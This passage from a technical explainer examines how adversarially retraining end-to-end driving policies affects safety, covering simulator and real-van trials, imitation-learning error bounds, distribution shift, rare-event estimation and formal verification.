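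| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 0.747 |
| | After open-loop stage | 9.8% | 42.9% | 0.788 |
| | After closed-loop stage | 4.9% | 85.9% | 0.954 |
| LAW | Original | 0% | 0% | 0.041 |
| | After open-loop stage | 0% | 22.7% | 0.985 |
| | After closed-loop stage | 1.8% | 42.3% | 0.962 |

After open-loop retraining, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian more than twice as often as before. A developer who had only the open-loop results would have released a considerably more dangerous model, believing it was safer.

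Luo and colleagues conclude that open-loop gains do not necessarily carry over to sustained driving, but they do not identify the exact cause. A likely cause is that the model's errors change the car's speed. On the expert's path, the car has already slowed to 4 metres per second when it reaches the parked vehicle. If the model is in control and slows down too little, the car arrives at a speed that the training data never paired with this view, and it has less room to stop.

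The closed-loop stage fits this explanation, because it supplied expert plans for the states that the model reached by itself. It reduced AutoVLA's rate of hitting the pedestrian to 12.3%, about a third of the original rate, but also slightly slowed its progress when there was no pedestrian. Luo and colleagues do not report a run with closed-loop retraining alone, so it is unclear whether the open-loop stage helped AutoVLA.

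In closed-loop tests, ReCogDrive hit the pedestrian far less often after the first stage, but it got past the crossing point safely in fewer than half of the scenes. The second stage doubled that share. Collision rates alone would not show most of this improvement, just as they do not show that the original LAW model fails to move.

### Five trials with a real van

Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a real electric Ford E-Transit van, without further training on real data. In an empty car park, they pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. The model controlled the van's speed. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake to prevent a collision. Each version of the model drove five trials with the dummy and five without.

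| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages | Median speed when the dummy appeared | Median time left to the crossing point | Median reduction in speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.96 m/s |
| After open-loop stage | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 3.6 s | 1.71 m/s |
| After closed-loop stage | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.77 m/s |

Five trials per version provide very little evidence. The open-loop version succeeded in four, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for its true success rate. The original succeeded in one, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 72%, so the two overlap widely. If these two versions were equally good and five of their ten trials succeeded, the open-loop version would get at least four of those successes by chance about 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 26% for the comparison with the closed-loop version, so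 the evidence that the open-loop version is better than that one is weaker still. All the trials also used one car park and one dummy, and the number of successes depends on when a safety driver decides to brake.

The speeds are more informative than the count. When the dummy appeared, the open-loop version was travelling more slowly than the original, as it had in simulation, and had almost twice as much time before reaching it. Multiplying the median speeds and times suggests that the dummy was about 10 metres away in the open-loop trials and just under 8 metres away in the original's. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from an easier encounter, unless the slower approach caused the greater distance. None of the three versions brought the van to a complete stop.

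The closed-loop version had performed best of the three in the simulator. Luo and colleagues suggest that its training put too much weight on the first point of each plan, half a second ahead, because the simulator carried out only that point. In the van, the model needed about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan, so the time for the first point had already passed. The van would then have depended on the later points, which had been given too little weight in training.

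The researchers also had every model plan from the same camera recordings, made while the rule-based expert drove the van in six runs with the dummy and three without it. The original ReCogDrive avoided the dummy in 78.1% of its plans, compared with 98.9% after the open-loop stage and 64.5% after the closed-loop stage. The open-loop version was again the best, but here the closed-loop version did worse than the original. The original's rate was twice its rate in the simulated test, so this scenario was probably easier.

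The other two models did not do as well on the real images. After open-loop retraining, AutoVLA's plans avoided the dummy more often (74.0%, up from 55.9%), but its progress without the dummy fell from 0.969 to 0.629. The same retraining had increased its progress in the simulated open-loop test. LAW almost completely reverted to barely moving. Open-loop retraining had reduced its rate of unnecessary braking from 100% to 0.6% in simulation, but on the images from the van the rate was 100% both before and after retraining.

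## What can be proved about robustness

Unlike a test, which covers only the drives that someone ran, a proof can cover infinitely many, so it could in principle establish how a retrained policy behaves in situations that nobody has simulated. However, the existing guarantees for imitation learning apply only to drives from the same mixture of scenarios as the training data, so they do not cover kinds of scenario missing from that mixture.

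### How errors grow with the length of a drive

Divide a drive into $T$ steps, at each of which the policy $\pi$ chooses an action. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car has crashed or left the road and 0 otherwise. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a drive and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

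$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from two factors of $T$. The policy has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, so it leaves the expert's path with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, it may meet states missing from its training data, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$.

If a policy makes two decisions a second and differs from the expert in 0.1% of them, a 100-second drive ($T=200$) can cost up to 40 more than the expert's. A drive twice as long can cost up to 160 more. Most policies will do better, but no better bound holds in general, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the drive's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) make this point in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced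 DAgger.

Their own bound uses the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, $\varepsilon_\pi$. It also needs a number $u$, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from the next step on. Then

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

The proof starts with a drive by the expert alone and hands over one more step to the policy at a time. Successive drives differ in a single action, which differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon_\pi$ on average and adds at most $u$ to the cost when it does. Over $T$ steps, this adds at most $uT\varepsilon_\pi$. With $u=5$ and the numbers above, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 40.

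DAgger is a way to obtain a policy with a low error rate in its own states. After a number of rounds $K$ that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, at least one of the policies $\hat\pi$ trained along the way satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_K + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_K$ is the average loss of the single policy that best fits the expert's labels on the states from all $K$ rounds. The $O(1)$ term does not grow with the length of the drive.

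### The conditions behind DAgger's bound

The expert must be available to label any state the policy reaches, which is possible with an algorithmic expert in a simulator but not with a fixed set of human recordings. The bound is also relative to the expert, so no amount of training removes the expert's own crashes from $J(\pi^*)$.

$\varepsilon_K$ stays high unless some policy in the class can fit the expert's labels. For example, if the expert brakes for a car outside the policy's field of view, training cannot remove that part of the loss.

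Mistakes must also be recoverable, meaning that $u$ is small. This condition fits adversarial scenarios poorly. In the cut-in example, the expert can avoid the crash only by braking within about 0.8 seconds. At the last moment when braking still works, a single decision to keep going makes the crash unavoidable and loses the rest of the drive. Then $u$ is close to $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of $T$. Adversarial search looks for such situations, so DAgger's bound is weakest where the loop collects its data.

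Finally, every round must draw its scenarios from the same distribution. The proof does allow some change, because it relies on a no-regret learner, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight even if an opponent chooses each round's loss. An adversarial search could be that opponent. But a low loss in one round would then apply only to that round's scenarios, and the next search may find others.

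Ross and colleagues also assume a strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The simplest version of their result assumes unlimited sampled drives in each round. With only a few, the number of rounds required grows with $u^2T^2$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the bounds as dependent on the loss a learner can achieve, and adds that expert corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

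### Querying the expert is not always better

The step from $T^2$ to $T$ made it look as if a learner needed access to the expert to avoid accumulating errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary supervised learning can do as well under certain conditions. They train the policy with the log loss, which penalises it for assigning a low probability to the expert's action. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can choose from, $|\Pi|$ their number and $n$ the number of recorded drives. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

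$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total cost a drive can have. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If a drive simply counts as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then $R=1$ and the length no longer appears, provided that longer drives do not require a larger set of policies.

The improvement comes from comparing whole drives instead of single steps. The policy and expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point in a drive is the same whichever of them is driving. Small errors therefore do not compound in the analysis. Foster and colleagues also constructed a simple problem in which no method can reduce the error below the order of $T/n$, even if it queries the expert and every mistake is recoverable. Queries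 therefore have no general advantage, though they can help with particular sets of policies.

The formula is more useful for understanding the role of drive length than for estimating how many drives a developer needs. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ policies. For that many policies, the guaranteed limit on additional crashes falls below 100% only after about 89 million recorded drives, though networks in practice learn from far fewer.

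The condition that $\Pi$ contains the expert is also hard to meet with a small network in a car. If no policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert, errors can accumulate again. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found that querying the expert is most useful in this case. Their algorithm, OVI, only has to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected result of each action if the expert continues afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the expert's exact behaviour, for example when several actions are equally good.

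They also proved that learning from recordings alone cannot offer the same guarantee. In simulated control tasks, OVI did better than DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Their theory assumes a finite list of actions and a learner that sees the same state as the expert, so it does not cover the case of the car outside the camera's view.

One result by Foster and colleagues comes close to a theoretical argument for adversarial search. They constructed a problem with a state that the expert never visits, but where the expert's answer would immediately identify the correct policy. Recordings never contain that state, and nothing in DAgger directs the policy there. An algorithm that deliberately steers to it learns the task from a handful of drives. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that a staged situation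 can teach a learner something it would take far longer to learn from ordinary driving, whether by the expert or the policy.

### Steering and braking are continuous

The log-loss result treats two actions as either identical or different. That works for a choice between left and right, but a policy that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner approximates a function to within $1/n$ from $n$ samples but still gets the exact value wrong with probability 1. With $\varepsilon$ close to 1, the classical bounds are vacuous. Another version of the result accounts for the size of the error, but it requires the penalty to rise gradually with that error. This condition can fail near a collision, where a few centimetres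 can change the outcome completely.

Simchowitz and colleagues then proved that the problem is not just one of bookkeeping. They constructed a family of control problems in which a learner can make its error $e_n$ on the expert's states small, yet its error when it acts by itself is at least

$$C\,\min\big(1.05^{\,T} e_n,\ c\big)$$

for a constant $C$ and a ceiling $c$ that depends on how abruptly the policy may change its actions. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 steps, and $1.05^{200}$ is about 17,000. This happens even though disturbances die out by themselves in these systems, with or without the expert in control.

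The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same action, each with its own expert. The recordings contain too little information to tell the systems apart. A policy that imitates either expert well will destabilise the other expert's system, so errors grow in one of the two systems whichever policy the learner picks.

This is a worst case, so it does not show that a driving policy's errors grow by 5% per step. The theorem covers smooth policies learned only from recordings, without knowledge of how the system responds to their actions. Developers know fairly precisely how a car responds to steering and braking, so driving fits the theorem's assumptions less closely.

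Simchowitz and colleagues also show that this construction does not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time, or to some that choose randomly among quite different actions. They find that ordinary imitation works if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out over neighbouring states. If the system can be unstable by itself, however, no method that relies on recordings alone avoids exponential error growth in the worst case. This result favours collecting expert labels in states the policy itself has reached, although it does not prove that any particular way of collecting them is enough.

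### No bound covers a missing kind of scenario

All these results compare policy and expert under one distribution of scenarios. Let $p(\xi)$ be the share of scenario $\xi$ in training, $q(\xi)$ its share on the road, and $\rho(\xi)$ the probability that the policy fails in it. The failure rate on the road is

$$\sum_\xi q(\xi)\rho(\xi)\ =\ \sum_\xi p(\xi)\,\frac{q(\xi)}{p(\xi)}\,\rho(\xi)\ \le\ \max_\xi\frac{q(\xi)}{p(\xi)}\ \sum_\xi p(\xi)\rho(\xi)$$

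The last sum is the failure rate under the training mixture, and the ratio $q/p$ determines how much of a guarantee still holds on the road. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes this ratio is either bounded or exactly known.

If blocked roads make up 0.2% of driving but only 0.01% of the training data, the ratio of the two is 20. A failure rate of 0.1% in training then guarantees a failure rate of at most 2% on the road. If the training data contains no blocked roads, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

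Oversampling critical situations, by contrast, only modestly weakens the guarantee for ordinary driving. When they make up half the training data, ordinary driving is about twice as common on the road as in training, so its guarantee weakens by a factor of about two.

A policy can succeed even when the ratio is infinite. RoG-DAgger handled most of the completely blocked roads in Fail2Drive without having trained on any. But a developer could not have deduced that success from the training results. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that without sufficient coverage of the new situations, estimating the error there reliably requires further assumptions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem in which no amount of labelled training data makes up for the lack of a sample from the new distribution.

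Limited guarantees are still possible. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example with $n$ equally common cases in training and one additional case in the test. The ratio of test probability to training probability is infinite for the new case, yet a bound that exploits the structure of the problem stays finite and shrinks as $n$ grows, partly because the new case makes up only one test in $n+1$.

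The same idea gives a simple bound for driving. A policy cannot fail more often than always, so if $U$ is the set of scenarios missing from training,

$$\text{failure rate on the road}\ \le\ w\sum_\xi p(\xi)\rho(\xi)\ +\ q(U)$$

where $w$ is the largest ratio among the scenarios that training did cover. If only blocked roads are missing, they add at most 0.2 percentage points. The difficulty is to find $q(U)$, because a developer can estimate the frequency of blocked roads from driving logs but not that of a hazard nobody has thought of or recorded.

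Dividing scenarios into kinds, and giving all cut-ins one ratio, also implicitly assumes that the policy treats all cut-ins alike. No two cut-ins are identical, and at the level of camera images practically every drive is new. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) avoids this assumption and guarantees the accuracy of its learned model only on the expert's recorded paths. Anything it proves about other states has to come from explicit assumptions about the system.

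### Total risk in an invented example

The effect on the road depends on how common each kind of scenario is and how often the policy fails in it. In the following example, all numbers are invented and each drive contains one scenario. The developers searched for cut-ins and junction conflicts but not for blocked roads.

| Scenario | Share of drives | Failure rate before | Contribution before | Failure rate after | Contribution after |
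|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.983 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Cut-ins | 0.010 | 20% | 0.20% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Junction conflicts | 0.005 | 30% | 0.15% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Blocked roads | 0.002 | 50% | 0.10% | 50% | 0.10% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.46% | | 0.21% |

Retraining reduces failures by 71% in the two kinds of scenario the search covered, cut-ins and junctions, but it reduces total risk by only 54%. Blocked roads now account for nearly half of the remaining risk. Even if further rounds eliminated every failure in cut-ins and at junctions, total risk would not fall below 0.11%.

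Forgetting could undo this improvement. If retraining raises the failure rate in ordinary driving from 0.01% to 0.3%, that row contributes 0.29% and the total is 0.49%, slightly worse than before retraining, even though the policy would look much safer in every adversarial test. The break-even point is an ordinary failure rate of about 0.26%, which a test with a few hundred ordinary drives could easily miss.

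### What a test without failures proves

How many drives would be enough? If a policy fails with probability $\rho$ in each of $N$ independent drives, the probability of seeing no failure is $(1-\rho)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\rho$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-\rho)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 300 drives without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The policy from the example, with its original failure rate of 0.46%, would pass such a test about a quarter of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below the break-even rate of 0.26% would take roughly 1,150 ordinary drives without a failure.

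The rule requires random draws from the distribution the developers care about, and a policy they fixed before the test. If they retrain ten times, test each version and keep one that passes, the 5% no longer applies. If all ten versions had failure rates at the bound, at least one would still pass by luck about 40% of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

An adversarial search that finds nothing gives no such bound, even after a million trials. The optimiser chooses each trial based on the previous ones, so the trials are neither independent nor representative of traffic. To treat an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety, one would need to know how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. That probability is unknown, and the comparison in CARLA showed that it differs between optimisers.

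A successful adversarial search proves that a failure exists, which random testing might take years to do, but it does not measure how often the failure will occur. A developer therefore needs both methods. A search that samples at random from a known distribution can also bound the failure rate, because the $3/N$ rule applies to it, but the bound holds only for that distribution.

### The minimax goal

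Developers could also aim for a policy whose worst case is as good as possible:

$$V\ =\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{\xi\in S}\ \rho_\pi(\xi)$$

Here $S$ is the set of solvable scenarios and $\rho_\pi(\xi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ fails in scenario $\xi$. Without the restriction to solvable scenarios, the maximum would be 1 for every policy, so the formula could not be used to compare policies. The loop resembles an attempt to solve this problem by alternating between search, which handles the maximum, and retraining, which handles the minimum.

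Alternating between adversarial search and retraining can go on forever without reaching the minimax solution. Suppose a pedestrian may step out from behind parked vans on either side of a street, and the camera images are identical until then. A policy that keeps right fails in 40% of cases when the pedestrian comes from the right, and never when the pedestrian comes from the left. The reverse is true of a policy that keeps left. A policy that stays in the middle fails in 10% of cases on either side, which makes it the minimax solution.

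If the policy starts by keeping right, the search finds the scenario with the pedestrian on the right, and retraining on that scenario alone makes the policy keep left. The next search finds the pedestrian on the left, and the policy moves back. Its worst-case failure rate stays at 40% in every round. If the developers keep both scenarios in the training data, keeping to one side fails in 20% of cases on average and staying in the middle fails in 10%, so retraining reaches the solution, which is to stay in the middle. This is a reason, besides the danger of forgetting, to keep scenarios from earlier rounds.

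A general guarantee follows from the definition of no-regret learning that Ross and colleagues use. Assume that in every round $k$ the search finds a scenario $\xi_k$ whose failure probability is within $\Delta$ of the worst for the current policy $\pi_k$. Retraining must have the no-regret property for failures, with a remainder $\gamma_K$ that shrinks as the number of rounds $K$ grows:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_{\pi_k}(\xi_k)\ \le\ \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_\pi(\xi_k)\ +\ \gamma_K$$

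The minimax policy fails with probability at most $V$ in every scenario, so the first term on the right is at most $V$. A car that picks one of the $K$ policies at random before each drive therefore fails with probability at most $V+\gamma_K+\Delta$ in any solvable scenario.

The practical loop lacks what these assumptions require. $\Delta$ is unknown because nobody knows how close a search has come to the true worst case. Imitation learning minimizes the distance to the expert's path rather than the probability of failure. The guarantee covers a policy chosen at random from all those the loop produces, but developers deploy the last one or the one with the best score.

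The minimax goal may also not be the right one. In the example with blocked roads, the worst failure rate is 50% before and after retraining, so there is no improvement by the minimax measure, although total risk has more than halved. The measure would also not reflect the rise in ordinary failures to 0.3%. A policy that hardly moves could score well, unless the definition of failure includes a lack of progress.

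### Estimating the frequency of rare failures

Rare-event estimation puts a number on total risk without waiting for failures to happen by chance. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, define the quantity of interest as

$$\rho = P_0\big(f(X)\le\gamma\big)$$

where $P_0$ is a probability model of normal traffic, $X$ is a scenario drawn from it, and $f$ measures safety, in their case by the shortest time-to-collision during the drive. A drive counts as dangerous if $f$ falls to the threshold $\gamma$ or below. Plain random sampling needs about $1/(\rho r^2)$ drives for a relative error of $r$. For the retrained policy in the invented example, with $\rho=0.21\%$, an estimate accurate to about 10% takes some 48,000 drives. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019)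 calculates that a probability of 0.001 and a relative error of 1% require ten million.

Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often and giving each one less weight. If $P_\theta$ is the altered distribution, the estimate is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)\le\gamma\}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities of a scenario under the two distributions, and the last factor is 1 for a dangerous drive and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, cut-ins make up 1% of traffic. If the developers make them half of 1,000 simulated drives, each failure in a cut-in has a weight of 0.010/0.5 = 0.02. A failure rate of 5% produces about 25 failures, and 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.05%, which is the correct contribution. Plain sampling would have produced only ten cut-ins and probably no failure or just one.

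O'Kelly and colleagues find a suitable $P_\theta$ with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of drives, picks out the most dangerous ones, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. In a motorway scenario with a learned driving policy, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The method doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it also works with camera-based networks.

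A related technique, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure. If one drive in ten comes within three seconds of a collision, one in ten of those comes within one second, and one in ten of those ends in a crash, the probability of a crash is 0.1%. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this to formally written traffic rules and reports better results than plain sampling or importance sampling.

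Unlike adversarial search, these estimates require knowing how likely each scenario is in real traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues learned $P_0$ from recordings of American motorway traffic, and they write that the result is meaningful only to the extent that $P_0$ can be estimated. The altered distribution $P_\theta$ must also be able to produce every scenario that $P_0$ can. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) includes this condition in its proof that the estimate is correct on average. If $P_\theta$ never produces a blocked road, the estimate for the retrained policy will be around 0.11% instead of 0.21%, with no warning that anything is missing.

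A good estimator can be a poor source of training data. Shah and colleagues point out that importance sampling quickly concentrates on failures and can miss scenarios where nothing goes wrong but a policy could still learn.

### Formal verification

Verification proves that a property holds for every state in a specified set, given a model of how the car and its surroundings behave. In the cut-in example, let the ego vehicle close in on the other car at $\Delta v$, start braking after a delay $t_r$ and decelerate at $a$. If the other car keeps its speed, the two do not collide as long as the initial gap $g$ satisfies

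$$g\ >\ \Delta v\,t_r + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}$$

With a closing speed of 8 metres per second, a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, every gap above 9.3 metres is safe. No search could test all of these gaps. But the proof assumes that the policy recognises the cut-in within half a second, that the road is dry enough for such braking and that the other car does not brake as well. The first assumption is by far the hardest to prove because it concerns a neural network that interprets camera images.

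O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a complete driving system, partly because no one has fully defined correct driving. They describe a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on whom it endangers, and a rulebook would need endless exceptions to cover such cases. Requiring a car never to crash is too strict, since other drivers can cause crashes that no policy could avoid.

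For a narrow part of the task, a proof can survive retraining. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, train a small network to steer along a given path. Its expert is a controller that recalculates the best steering over a short horizon at every step. The car's state $x$ consists of its sideways error, its heading error and the rates at which the two are changing. The researchers look for a positive definite matrix $P$ such that

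$$V(x) = x^{\mathsf T}Px$$

decreases at every step until the errors are gone. $V$ acts as a measure of distance from the correct path, so a steady decrease proves that the car returns to it from any initial error in the model.

During retraining, a penalty grows without limit as the network approaches the point where the proof would fail. If an update goes past that point, the algorithm replaces the updated parameters with the nearest ones for which the proof holds. Vu and colleagues combine this with DAgger, so only controllers with a valid proof drive the car while it collects new data.

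The proof relies on a bicycle model with small angles and tyre forces proportional to slip. These assumptions are reasonable for gentle steering but not for ice or an emergency swerve at the limit of grip. Vu and colleagues tested the method with a small vehicle on an indoor track. They prove that the car follows its path, but their model has no other road users, so the proof does not cover avoiding collisions with them.
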